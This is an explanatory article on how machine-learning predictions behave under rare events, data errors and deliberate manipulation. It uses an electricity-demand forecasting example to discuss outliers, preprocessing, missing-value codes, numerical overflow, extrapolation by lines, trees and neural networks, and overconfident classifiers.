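# Stability of machine-learning predictions under extreme, anomalous or manipulated inputs

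## What are extreme and anomalous inputs, and what does it mean for a prediction to be stable?

A machine-learning model is a rule for making predictions whose numerical settings are learned from past examples rather than chosen by a programmer. It takes in measurements and produces an estimate, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the track of a storm. Sometimes it will receive measurements unlike any in its examples, because a heatwave breaks the record, a sensor fails, or someone deliberately alters a figure. Statisticians have written about such values since the eighteenth century, and security researchers and machine-learning engineers have more recently studied the same problem under other names. They all want to know how much a prediction changes when the input is unusual and, less obviously, how much it should change.

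A *feature* is a measured quantity that a model takes as input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates a predictive model's training stage from its deployment stage. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to make its errors small on past records that include the right answer. After deployment, the model predicts the answer for new records that lack one. The task is called regression if the answer is a quantity rather than a category.

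Take a power company that wants to forecast demand from the day's temperature. From a few years of records it fits a straight line:

demand in megawatts = 800 + 10 × temperature in °C

All the records come from days between 0 and 35 °C, which is the *training range*. Within this range, the predictions run from 800 to 1,150 MW. The prediction for a 22 °C day is 1,020 MW.

One summer, the finished model receives three unusual values. On the first day the temperature is 41 °C, and the formula gives 1,210 MW. A week later the thermometer shows 22 °C, but a clerk types 220, and the formula gives 3,000 MW, more than two and a half times anything it produces within the training range. On another 22 °C day, someone who wants the company to buy more power than it needs changes the figure to 26, and the formula gives 1,060 MW, which is 40 MW too high. The model is extrapolating at 41 and 220, meaning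 that it has no records to support its predictions there, but 26 is within the training range.

### Rare events, errors and manipulation

Statisticians call a value that lies far from the rest an *outlier*. The standards body ASTM International, in its *Standard Practice for Dealing With Outlying Observations* (2021), defines an outlier as an extreme observation that appears to deviate markedly from the other members of its sample, and leaves it to the analyst to judge which observations qualify. In one of the standard's worked examples, ten measurements of the breaking strength of copper wire run from 568 to 596 pounds. One common test marks the 596 as suspect at the 5 percent level, but another does not.

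A value can be far from the rest and still be correct. *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples* (Grubbs, 1974) distinguishes outliers that are only extreme cases of ordinary variability, which the analyst should keep, from those caused by a faulty procedure or a recording mistake. The 41 °C day is a case of variability, and the 220 is a recording mistake. The current standard makes the same distinction, and its rule for a reading the experimenter knows to be faulty is to discard it "whether or not it agrees with the rest of the data". A wrong value can also look ordinary. If the clerk had typed 23 instead of 22, no outlier test would have caught the mistake.

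Some values are anomalous only in context. Foorthuis (2020), in *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies*, gives the example of a temperature that is unusually high for winter but normal in summer. The demand model's only input is temperature, so it predicts 1,020 MW for a 22 °C day in January, as it does for any other 22 °C day, although people may be using electricity quite differently.

Older classifications of anomalies by cause largely omit malice. Foorthuis collected many of them, and the fullest lists procedural errors, extraordinary events such as a hurricane, extraordinary observations that nobody can explain, and unusual combinations of normal values. By his account, anomalies became important for detecting intruders in computer systems only at the end of the 1980s. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint effort by Microsoft and Harvard,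 catalogues failures caused by an adversary together with unintended ones.

That split between intended and unintended is too coarse for the power company. The 41 and the 220 are both *natural anomalies*, meaning that nobody intended them, but the company should plan for the heatwave and ignore the typing error. It needs to distinguish three causes: a true rare event, an error, and *data manipulation*, the deliberate alteration of data to change what a model predicts. Foorthuis leaves cause out of his typology because the data usually do not reveal it. That is a fair reason for someone building a detector, but a weaker one for someone deciding what to do about a reading, because the right decision depends on the cause even when the cause is hard to find out.

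The example also shows why the size of an error is a bad guide to its risk. The typing error adds 1,980 MW to the forecast, which anyone at the control desk would see is wrong, but the forged 26 adds only 40 MW and is a plausible temperature for a mild afternoon.

### Where the value enters

A bad reading at prediction time spoils only one forecast because it doesn't change the numbers 800 and 10 in the formula, but a bad record in the training data can change them and so affect every later forecast.

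Deliberate manipulation is called *evasion* when it changes the input to an already trained model, and *poisoning* when it changes the data from which a model learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes evasion as a search near a given input while the model stays fixed, and poisoning as an attack on the learning algorithm through its training sample. A poisoner may insert new records or modify existing ones.

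| Cause | At prediction time | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Rare event | A true 41 °C day arrives | The records include a true 41 °C day from an earlier summer |
| Error | A clerk types 220 for 22 | A past day of 22 °C sits in the archive as 220 |
| Manipulation | Somebody raises 22 to 26 (evasion) | Somebody alters or adds past days (poisoning) |

Research has tended to treat manipulated inputs (the bottom row) separately from the other two rows. Vassilev and colleagues cover manipulated inputs and exclude failures without an adversary, while the statistical literature on outliers developed around the other two rows.

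In practice the columns overlap, since today's input is often next year's training record. If the company refits its line every spring, last summer's 220 goes into the new fit unless someone has removed it. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Part of what users typed to it was used to retrain it, so earlier conversations tainted later ones. In their table of attacks, they classify neither altering a query nor contaminating the training data as a traditional access violation, because the attacker can send data the same way everyone else does. For example, someone could produce the reading of 26 by putting a lamp next to the thermometer.

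### Stable under which change?

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) proposes a common account of the many uses of "robust" in machine learning, in which a claim of robustness must specify four things. The *target* is what should hold steady, and the *modifier* is what changes. The *domain* is the range of changes that count, and the *tolerance* is how much movement in the target is acceptable. The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance.

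In the demand model the target is the predicted demand and the modifier is the temperature reading. Write f(x) for the prediction at reading x, D for the set of altered readings under consideration, and α for the tolerance in megawatts. The condition is then

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ α for every x′ in D.

Since the line has a slope of 10, the left-hand side is 10 × |x′ − x|. A thermometer error of up to 1 °C can shift the forecast by at most 10 MW, so a company that tolerates 15 MW may call the model stable. If readings can be off by 4 °C, the shift can reach 40 MW, and the model no longer counts as stable. It would count as stable again, without any change to the model, if the company raised its tolerance to 50 MW.

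Freiesleben and Grote also allow the modifier to be anything that comes before the target in the making of the model, including the training data. One can then ask how far the forecast for a 22 °C day moves when a stated number of past records change and the company refits the line. *Stability* is how little a prediction changes under a stated change to the input or the training data. It comes in degrees, and the tolerance sets the cutoff between stable and unstable.

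How much a prediction should be allowed to change depends on the model's use. Freiesleben and Grote would accept much less change in predictions that support clinical decisions than in those that identify emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Official documents often don't specify which output must stay stable or against what. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) found that the European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness from high-risk systems but gives no metric or threshold. They report that the only international standard on robustness the EU had adopted by then describes it as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No useful model can meet that description if it is taken literally. Freiesleben and Grote cite the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory, which imply that any given model's performance drops on some data.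 Tamponi and colleagues propose that sector-specific standards specify which output must stay stable and against what.

### Stable is not the same as correct

Suppose the company replaces its line with a model that predicts 1,000 MW at every temperature. The prediction is perfectly stable because it stays the same whether the temperature reading is true, mistyped or forged. The model would pass a test under "any circumstances", but it is useless because it recommends the same purchase for a cool spring day and a heatwave. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, temperature is no longer a cause of the prediction, so robustness holds trivially.

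Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), who manage model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, turn this into practical advice in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. Predictions should hold steady under small *perturbations*, which are changes that a tester applies to the input, but should change when an important variable changes a lot. If they don't, the model is flat and has perhaps learned too little from its data. Freiesleben and Grote go further and see little point in analysing a model's robustness until it does well on ordinary data. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) take the same position in *Machine Learning Robustness*.

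Ben Braiek and Khomh also focus on a model's performance rather than its predictions, calling a model robust if changes in the input do not push its performance below a permitted level. Much of the literature uses the word this way. Robustness in this sense can conflict with keeping the prediction itself stable. On the 41 °C day, for example, performance holds up only if the forecast changes with the weather.

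A line of arithmetic keeps the two apart. If y is the demand that actually occurs, then

f(x′) − y = [f(x′) − f(x)] + [f(x) − y].

The error after a change equals the original error plus the movement of the prediction. Suppose demand on the day of the forged reading is 1,050 MW. From the true temperature of 22 °C, the model would have predicted 1,020 MW, which is 30 MW too low. From the forged 26 °C, it predicts 1,060 MW, which is 10 MW too high. The forgery happens to improve the forecast, so anyone who checks only the error will find nothing wrong, even though the prediction moved by 40 MW. For this reason, Prakash R and colleagues measure stability against the model's original prediction rather than the true outcome.

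An acknowledged weakness of the measure is that a large change in a prediction may correctly reflect a real, abrupt change in the quantity being predicted. If air conditioners come on at around 25 °C and electricity demand jumps there, a good model's prediction will jump too, and a tester who raises temperature readings from 24.5 to 25.5 °C will see what looks like instability.

Of the three strange inputs, the company would want only the 41 °C reading to change its forecast. The line puts demand 190 MW above its figure for 22 °C, and whether or not that is the right amount, an unchanged forecast would be no help in a heatwave. For the 220 and the forged 26, the company wants 1,020 MW, the prediction for the true temperature. The 220 is easy to recognise as an error, since no outdoor thermometer shows such a value. The model cannot detect the forged 26, however. The formula should return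 1,060 MW on a genuine 26 °C day and 1,020 MW on the forged day, but it receives only the number 26, so it must return the same prediction both times. A more elaborate curve would have the same problem. Telling the two days apart requires information from another source, perhaps a second thermometer.

### Average case and worst case

Another model might follow the line everywhere except in a narrow range around 22.3 °C, where a quirk of training makes its forecast several hundred megawatts too high. If a tester makes small random changes to a 22 °C reading, nearly all the changed readings will fall outside that range, so the forecast will change little on average, even though the worst-case change is several hundred megawatts.

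The average and the worst case are both legitimate summaries of stability. Prakash R and colleagues use an average as their standard measure and note that the largest change among those tried would give a worst-case view. Freiesleben and Grote relate this contrast to the difference between uncertainty quantification and robustness. An estimate of uncertainty weights each possible change by its likelihood, whereas robustness treats all changes within the domain equally, so one bad value is enough to violate it. They warn that the weighted figure can be reassuring even when an unlikely case would be devastating.

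Which summary the company needs again depends on the cause. Typing errors and sensor noise are not chosen to do harm, and an average over realistic errors describes their effect fairly well. Somebody who can try out readings will look for 22.3, so only the worst case matters against that person. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats robust learning as a local worst-case problem, in which predictions should be stable around typical data but not necessarily everywhere. Rare events fit neither description well, because nobody chooses the weather to cause errors, yet the grid still has to get through a rare day of extreme weather.

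*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts ordinary training, "accurate, yet brittle", with training against the worst case, "robust, yet conservative". It proposes a middle course in which predictions must hold steady under most changes, but not all. The model with the sliver at 22.3 °C would pass such a test if the sliver were narrow enough. This allowance is sensible for typing errors, but it offers little protection against a person who has time to search for an input that changes the prediction.

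## What happens to an extreme value before it reaches the model?

So far the power company's formula has used the temperature exactly as the clerk typed it. Most models instead get their readings through a data pipeline, a chain of programs that reads files, converts units, fills gaps and puts the features on a common scale. Any of these steps can hide an extreme value, and some can spread its effect to readings that were fine.

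The pipeline itself can also produce the 220. NOAA's worldwide archive of weather-station records stores temperatures as whole numbers in tenths of a degree, according to its guide, *README FILE FOR DAILY GLOBAL HISTORICAL CLIMATOLOGY NETWORK (GHCN-DAILY)*. A maximum of 22.0 °C therefore appears as 220, and a program that doesn't divide by ten passes on 220. In *Testing the Robustness of Machine Learning Models Through Mutations*, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and Merayo deliberately added this kind of error to road-traffic data, turning 18.27 into 1.827, 182.7 or 1827. They also added wrong signs, wrong digits and badly filled gaps.

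### Scaling, clipping and ranking

Many learning methods work poorly when one feature runs from 0 to 35 and another from 0 to a million, so the pipeline rescales them. The company's training days have a mean temperature of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 8. Suppose the median is also 20, a quarter of the days were below 14, a quarter were above 26, and 58 percent were no warmer than 22. The interquartile range, which is the span of the middle half of the readings, is then 12 degrees.

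| Operation | Formula | 22 | 36 | 41 | 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | (x − mean) / standard deviation | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.63 | 25 |
| Min–max scaling | (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) | 0.63 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 6.29 |
| Median scaling | (x − median) / interquartile range | 0.17 | 1.33 | 1.75 | 16.7 |
| Rank (quantile) transformation | share of training days at or below x | 0.58 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
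| Clipping to the training range | min(max(x, 0), 35) | 22 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Standardisation, min–max scaling and median scaling only shift and stretch the temperature scale. If the company refits its line on standardised temperatures z, it gets demand = 1,000 + 80z, and z = 25 gives the same 3,000 MW as before. Rescaling alone therefore doesn't protect a linear model from extreme values. Méndez and colleagues found in preliminary runs that normalising their data made little difference, and left the step out.

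The scalers do differ when the data used to fit them contain outliers. *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers*, a worked example by RV, Lemaitre and Unterthiner for the software library scikit-learn, rescales Californian housing data. Most districts average at most six people per home, but a few have recorded averages above 1,200. Min–max scaling squeezes the average occupancy of all the ordinary districts into the interval from 0 to 0.005. Standardisation leaves most of these values between −0.2 and 0.2, while most values of another feature, median income, spread from −2 to 4. Median scaling puts the bulk of both features between about −2 and 3, because a few huge values barely move a median or a quartile, but the huge values themselves remain far outside that range.

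Clipping replaces a value outside a set range with the nearest limit of that range. When the temperature is clipped to the training range, the forecast for a reading of 220 drops from 3,000 MW to 1,150 MW, which reduces the overestimate from 1,980 MW to 130 MW. A day that really reaches 41 °C also gets a forecast of 1,150 MW, 60 MW lower than without clipping, so whether clipping is worthwhile depends on which kind of day the company expects. Clipping also makes a faulty reading harder to notice, because control-desk staff would question a forecast of 3,000 MW but could accept 1,150 MW as normal for a hot afternoon.

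Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, use a softer limit in RealMLP, a neural network for tables. They first apply median scaling, which gives a value z, and then compute

f(z) = z / √(1 + (z/3)²).

Near zero this is almost exactly z, and it always stays between -3 and 3. The value for 22 hardly changes, while those for 36, 41 and 220 become 1.22, 1.51 and 2.95. The readings keep their order, and the gap between a heatwave and a typing error is smaller but still there.

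A rank transformation removes that gap. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *QuantileTransformer* maps new values outside the fitted range to the bounds of the output. For the demand model, 36 and 220 become the same number, and no later step that receives only the transformed value can tell them apart. The model therefore makes the same forecast for a record heatwave as it does for 35 °C.

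Converting values to ranks also spreads out values that are close together, so a transformation that limits the effect of gross errors can make a model more sensitive to small, plausible ones. The forged change from 22 to 26 moves the rank from 0.58 to 0.75, or 17 percent of the full scale, compared with 11 percent on the min–max scale. If forecasts rose in proportion to rank from 800 to 1,150 MW, the forgery would shift the forecast by about 60 MW instead of 40.

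### One bad reading in a batch

A scaler uses values such as the minimum and maximum. The safe choice is to compute them once, from the training data, and keep them fixed. Some pipelines instead refit the scaler on each batch of readings.

Take a batch of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 220. On min–max scaled temperatures u, the company's line is demand = 800 + 350u.

| Reading (°C) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 220 |
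|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, fixed at training | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 6.29 |
| Forecast (MW) | 900 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 3,000 |
| Scaled, refitted on the batch | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Forecast (MW) | 800 | 808 | 817 | 825 | 1,150 |

With the fixed scaler, one forecast is absurd and four are right. With the refitted scaler, the bad reading compresses the four good ones into a range of 0 to 0.07, and the forecast for the 25 °C day falls by 225 MW. The 220 now gets a believable forecast of 1,150 MW, so the damage has moved from the faulty reading to the good ones. Refitting is a mistake even in a clean batch, because if only the four good readings arrive, the 25 °C day becomes the maximum and its forecast rises to 1,150 MW.

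Refitted standardisation can also hide an extreme value. The reading of 220 inflates the batch's standard deviation to 81, so it lies only 2.0 standard deviations above the batch mean. No reading in a batch of five can lie further out than that, so a rule that rejects anything beyond three standard deviations will never reject anything. Refitted median scaling is more robust, because the median and quartiles of this batch would be the same for any fifth reading of 25 or more.

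The choice of reference rows is especially visible in tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that predict for a new table by reading its labelled rows, without further training. *RoFE* (2026) describes the preprocessing of one such model, TabICL, which computes its means and standard deviations from the labelled rows only. A value of 220 among the rows awaiting a prediction therefore does not affect how the others are scaled. TabICL then clips standardised values to the range from −100 to 100, which leaves the 220 unchanged because its standardised value is only 25. After clipping, TabICL applies a power transformation and a step that removes outliers.

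### Units and missing values

*RoFE* also proves that a unit error leaves standardised values unchanged if it affects every value in the table. If every temperature t becomes ct + b, with c positive, the mean m becomes cm + b and the standard deviation s becomes cs. The standardised value is then (ct + b − cm − b) / cs = (t − m) / s. A company that keeps its whole archive and all new readings in Fahrenheit therefore gets the same standardised inputs as one that uses Celsius.

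Forecasts become unreliable when only some temperature readings switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A 22 °C day reaches the model as 71.6, and the resulting forecast of 1,516 MW looks wrong. A 5 °C day reaches the model as 41, the same value as a record heatwave in Celsius, and the forecast is 1,210 MW instead of 850 MW.

Missing values cause similar confusion when a number stands for them. NOAA's files use −9999, which appears even in the file of a station that never missed a day, because every month has 31 slots and April fills only 30. *Data Smells in Public Datasets* (2022) lists −9999 and −6666 as examples of such codes. A code enters the demand formula as a very low temperature, so −999 gives −9,190 MW. Clipping −999 to the training range first gives 800 MW, an ordinary forecast for a freezing day. The order of steps also matters, because a program that divides NOAA's column by ten before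 removing the codes turns −9999 into −999.9, and a later search for −9999 finds nothing.

*Guidelines for Research Data Integrity (GRDI)* recommends replacing artificial codes with "NA", for "not available". It also warns against recording an instrument's limit as if it were a measurement. If a thermometer can't read above 40 °C, it cuts off higher heatwave temperatures before any software runs, and the archive should show that the true value was higher.

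Codes do less harm when the model has learned what they mean. *Knockout* (2024) trains models with deliberate placeholders, such as −1 for a feature scaled to between 0 and 1. The demand line was not trained this way, so it multiplies the code by 10.

The usual alternative is imputation, or filling the gap with an estimate. Filling in the mean temperature gives a forecast of 1,000 MW, and filling in yesterday's temperature repeats yesterday's forecast. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) fills missing numbers with zero in its neural-network experiments and also applies a quantile transformation that maps values to a bell curve centred on zero. In such a pipeline, a filled-in zero represents the median temperature if it is added after the transformation, but 0 °C if it is added before.

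Any of these fillings can mislead if readings don't go missing at random. Suppose the company's thermometer tends to fail in extreme heat. Mean imputation then leads the model to forecast average demand on the days when demand is highest. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on another tabular foundation model, describes attaching a marker to each missing cell so that the network can use the gap as information.

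Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, did the opposite for a dementia risk score built on about 500,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. Whether a participant lacks a measurement depends partly on their health and on how the study collected its data, and clinics may collect theirs differently. Kavaklı and Tek therefore filled each gap with a random draw from the observed values, to keep the model from using the pattern of missing values. Their concern also applies to the power company. If its model has learned to treat a missing reading as a sign of heat, its predictions will go wrong once someone unplugs the thermometer or replaces it with one that can record the heat.

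Few practitioners seem to weigh these options. In *To impute or not to impute*, Chen and Cummings (2025) surveyed 70 machine-learning researchers and engineers and concluded that most did not make informed decisions about missing data.

### Infinity, not-a-number and overflow

Computer arithmetic has special values for results it cannot represent as ordinary numbers. *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024) explains that a result too large for the number format, called an overflow, becomes infinity, as does a nonzero number divided by zero. An invalid operation, such as zero divided by zero, gives "not a number", or NaN. A naively written min–max scaler that refits on each batch produces NaN whenever a batch contains a single day, because it divides zero by zero.

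*ATTNChecker* (2024) describes how infinities and NaNs spread through the matrix multiplications inside a neural network, and how two very large finite numbers can combine into an infinity. When a scaler is refitted on a batch, a single NaN makes the batch mean NaN, which makes every forecast in the batch NaN too. scikit-learn's quantile transformation avoids this by ignoring NaNs when it fits and passing them through unchanged.

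Overflow happens at smaller values in low-precision formats, which many networks use to save memory and time. The largest finite number in the common 16-bit format, half precision, is 65,504. The square of 220 is 48,400, which fits, but the square of 999 is too large. The code −9999 is rounded to −10,000, so an exact search for it fails again. Smooth clipping in half precision would turn this missing-day code into the median value, because the squared term in the formula overflows to infinity and dividing by infinity gives zero. This doesn't happen in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, where the square fits.

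Whether anybody notices depends mostly on the software around the model:

| What arrives | What the demand line returns | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The word "missing" in a numeric column | The program stops | Loud |
| NaN, in software that rejects it | The program stops | Loud |
| NaN, in plain arithmetic | NaN | Silent until someone reads the forecast |
| −999, unclipped | −9,190 MW | Silent until someone reads the forecast |
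| −999, clipped to the training range | 800 MW | Silent |
| Infinity, replaced by the mean | 1,000 MW | Silent |
| 5 °C reported in Fahrenheit | 1,210 MW | Silent |

*The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data* (2022) notes that many implementations of learning algorithms cannot handle NaN, which at least makes the missing value easier to notice. According to *Testing GPU Numerics*, Nvidia's graphics processors have no mechanism to detect a NaN exception or raise a signal, whereas ordinary processors do. A range check may also miss NaN, because every ordering comparison with NaN is false. A rule that rejects readings below −50 or above 60 therefore lets NaN through, while a rule that accepts only readings between −50 and 60 stops it.

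A program that crashes on bad input can also cause harm. In November 2025, an oversized feature file crashed Cloudflare's bot-detection software and took many websites down. But when the bad input is a single temperature reading, a stopped program is usually easier to repair than weeks of plausible but wrong forecasts.

### Preprocessing in current tabular models

Holzmüller and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, varying the preprocessing in a simplified RealMLP across 71 classification and 47 regression datasets. Compared with median scaling plus smooth clipping, average regression error rose by 9.5 percent without the clipping, by 8.8 percent with standardisation alone, and by only 1.2 percent with standardisation followed by smooth clipping. For regression, clipping therefore mattered far more than the choice of scaler. scikit-learn's quantile transformation raised the error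 by 6.3 percent. In classification the differences were smaller, and dropping the clipping had no clear effect.

The network had been tuned on these same datasets, which probably favours its own preprocessing. In a plain neural network, replacing quantile inputs with median scaling and smooth clipping cut error by 4.3 percent on the separate regression test sets but raised it by 1.6 percent on the original regression sets.

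Current practice is just as mixed. *OmniTabBench* (2026), a large comparison of tabular models, replaces infinities and missing numbers with the column mean, clips most numeric columns at their 5th and 95th percentiles, and then applies a quantile transformation. On the company's data, this clipping would cap the temperatures of the hottest 5% of ordinary days along with the errors. Prior Labs instead averages the predictions of several copies of TabPFN-3 whose inputs are transformed differently, some with soft clipping and some with quantiles, "to balance stability and sensitivity". An outlier that gets through one transformation therefore distorts only some of the predictions in the average.

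Extra preprocessing by the user now does little to improve the accuracy of the strongest of these models. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried up to 26 additional steps, including logarithms, min–max scaling and binning, on each of 13 small datasets. The best step for each dataset reduced regression error by a median of only 0.19 percent in TabPFN-3, compared with 2.06 percent in TabPFN's second version, and the typical step did not help.

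These comparisons all measure average error on benchmark tables, which is not a direct measure of stability. A method can score well because it handles the outliers in the data or because the data contains very few. A direct test would insert an extreme value such as 220 and measure how much each prediction changes. *Better by Default* comes closest, because regression error weights large misses heavily. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) deliberately alters the data, but it compares accuracy rather than the change in each prediction.

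## What does a model predict for an input far outside its training data?

If the reading of 220 gets through the pipeline unchanged, the forecast depends on the kind of model. Between 0 and 35 °C, the company has plenty of records, so most reasonable models fitted to them give nearly the same forecasts. Above 35 °C it has none, and each kind of model extrapolates according to its mathematical form.

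### Lines, trees and neighbours

The company's line adds 10 MW for every degree at any temperature, so it predicts 3,000 MW at 220 °C. A small error in the slope also causes a larger forecast error the further the reading is from the average day. If the slope is too steep by 1 MW per degree but the forecast is still right for the average day of 20 °C, it is 15 MW too high at 35 °C and 200 MW too high at 220 °C.

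A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as "is the temperature above 33 °C?", and ends in a leaf that stores the average demand of the training days with the same answers. Suppose the hottest leaf holds the days above 33 °C, and their average demand was 1,140 MW. The tree then predicts 1,140 MW at 34 °C, 41 °C and 220 °C. A random forest averages many such trees and a boosted ensemble adds up many small ones, so their predictions are also constant above the highest temperature threshold in any of their trees. Tree models therefore behave much like a model whose temperature input is clipped, and have the same drawback that predicted demand stops rising in an extreme heatwave, even if actual demand doesn't.

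Nearest-neighbour methods also return a value from the edge of the data. If the five hottest days average 34.6 °C, a five-neighbour model predicts 1,146 MW for any temperature far above 35 °C.

With several features, an extreme value also changes which records count as near. Say the model uses standardised temperature and humidity. For a reading of 35 °C, a training day at 34 °C is only 0.016 farther in squared distance than one at 35 °C, so humidity largely decides which hot days are neighbours. For a mistyped reading of 220, the same one-degree gap adds 5.8, more than the 4 added by a humidity difference of two standard deviations, so humidity has little effect on which days are neighbours.

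Kernel methods weight every training day by its similarity to the new one. With a common bell-shaped weight of width 5 °C, a training day at 35 °C gets a weight of 0.49 when the new reading is 41 °C, and about 10⁻²⁹⁷ when it is 220 °C. If the method divides by the total weight, the hottest days dominate the average and the forecast is close to 1,150 MW, although in 32-bit arithmetic all the weights round to zero and the division gives NaN. Without that division, the weighted sum is practically zero and the forecast is the model's default, which is 1,000 MW if the company subtracted the mean demand before fitting and 0 MW if it didn't.

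### Neural networks continue in a straight line

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU network, the function returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A very small one could be

demand = 800 + 10 × max(0, x) + 5 × max(0, x − 25).

The network's prediction follows the company's line up to 25 °C and then rises by 15 MW per degree, perhaps because air conditioners come on. None of the network's units switches on or off above 25 °C, so the slope stays the same at all higher temperatures, and the network predicts 1,290 MW at 41 °C and 3,975 MW at 220 °C. It predicts 800 MW for every reading below zero, including the missing-value code −999.

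The last slope can depend on very few training records. Suppose training adds one more unit, 20 × max(0, x − 34), to match a couple of unusually busy hot days. This unit raises the forecast by 20 MW at 35 °C, too little to notice, but by 3,720 MW at 220 °C. Bad training records can distort a model's predictions in the same way.

| Model | At 41 | At 220 | For each further degree |
|---|---|---|---|
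| Line | 1,210 MW | 3,000 MW | +10 MW |
| Tree | 1,140 MW | 1,140 MW | No change |
| Five nearest neighbours | 1,146 MW | 1,146 MW | No change |
| Kernel sum, default 1,000 MW | Depends on the width | 1,000 MW | No change |
| ReLU network with a bend at 25 °C | 1,290 MW | 3,975 MW | +15 MW |

Any ReLU network has a finite number of straight pieces, so it must become straight eventually. That fact alone doesn't reveal how soon. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a result about the rate. Take any direction v from the origin and move out along it to the point tv. Their theorem states that, for a further step of length h,

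f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β × h as t grows,

where β is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The average slope over the step comes within ε of β once t is of order 1/ε, so the guaranteed deviation shrinks to a tenth at ten times the distance.

The proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared error, in an idealised setting of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that the pattern is much more general. They fitted straight lines to the predictions of ordinary trained networks outside the training range, along directions from the origin. The R² of these fits, the share of variation explained by the line, was always above 0.99, and the predictions became linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

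A network like this cannot continue a curve beyond its training data. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but did well on linear ones. Extrapolating a linear function still requires suitable training data. A second theorem guarantees that the network converges to a linear target as the number of records grows, if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Temperatures from 0 to 35 °C miss the negative direction, while standardised temperatures, which run from −2.5 to 1.9, cover both directions. The condition is harder to meet with more features. When Xu and colleagues held one feature constant during training, or allowed only one sign for some features, extrapolation errors became much larger. If a company's records all come from weekdays, a feature that distinguishes weekdays from weekends is constant in the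 same way.

Many current networks, including most transformers, use smoother units. A GELU unit computes x × Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is almost exactly x for large positive x and almost zero for large negative x. A network of GELU units can still grow on both sides of the data, although each unit goes flat on one side. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a 64-unit GELU network on f(x) = x² for x between −3 and 3. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200. The true value at both points is 40,000.

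The signs of the input weights explain this. Of the 64 units, the 34 with positive weights determine the output on the right, and the 30 with negative weights determine it on the left. Fourteen of 15 networks of various widths behaved this way. In the exception, every input weight was positive after training, so the output was flat on the left. A network of sigmoid units, which are bounded at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Those levels are unrelated to the function it had learned, which equals 9 at the edge of the training range.

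All of this assumes that the extreme value reaches the network at full size. The smooth clipping in RealMLP keeps every input between −3 and 3. If a network predicts 1,000 MW for the median temperature and adds 120 MW per unit of the clipped value, it predicts 1,354 MW for the reading of 220 and cannot exceed 1,360 MW. Without clipping, it would predict 3,000 MW, so knowing the model family isn't enough to predict how a model will behave.

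### Confidence far from the data

A failure by a classifier, a model that predicts a category, is harder to notice than a wild forecast because the classifier's output always looks like a reasonable probability.

Suppose the company also wants to know whether it will need its reserve plant. A classifier computes a score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which for two scores s₁ and s₂ is

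p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

Let the score for "needed" be 0.2 × (x − 30) and the score for "not needed" be 0.

| Reading (°C) | Score for "needed" | Probability of "needed" |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 30 | 0 | 50% |
| 35 | 1 | 73% |
| 41 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 60 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 220 | 38 | 100%, to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The typing error raises the predicted probability from 17 percent to a value so close to 1 that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The classifier makes its most confident prediction for this reading, even though it has less evidence about it than about any other.

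Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU classifiers in general make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and each class's score is a linear function within each region. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to distance, and since softmax takes exponentials, the probability of the leading class tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical weights in a region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

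A mistyped feature value in a wide table moves the input parallel to that feature's axis rather than directly away from the origin. The argument still holds if the leading class's score grows faster with that feature than the other classes' scores do.

Adjusting the probabilities afterwards doesn't remove the problem. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a constant. Dividing by 10 lowers the probability at 220 to 98 percent, but at 2,200 it is again almost 100 percent. Hein and colleagues conclude that fixing the problem requires changing the network or its training.

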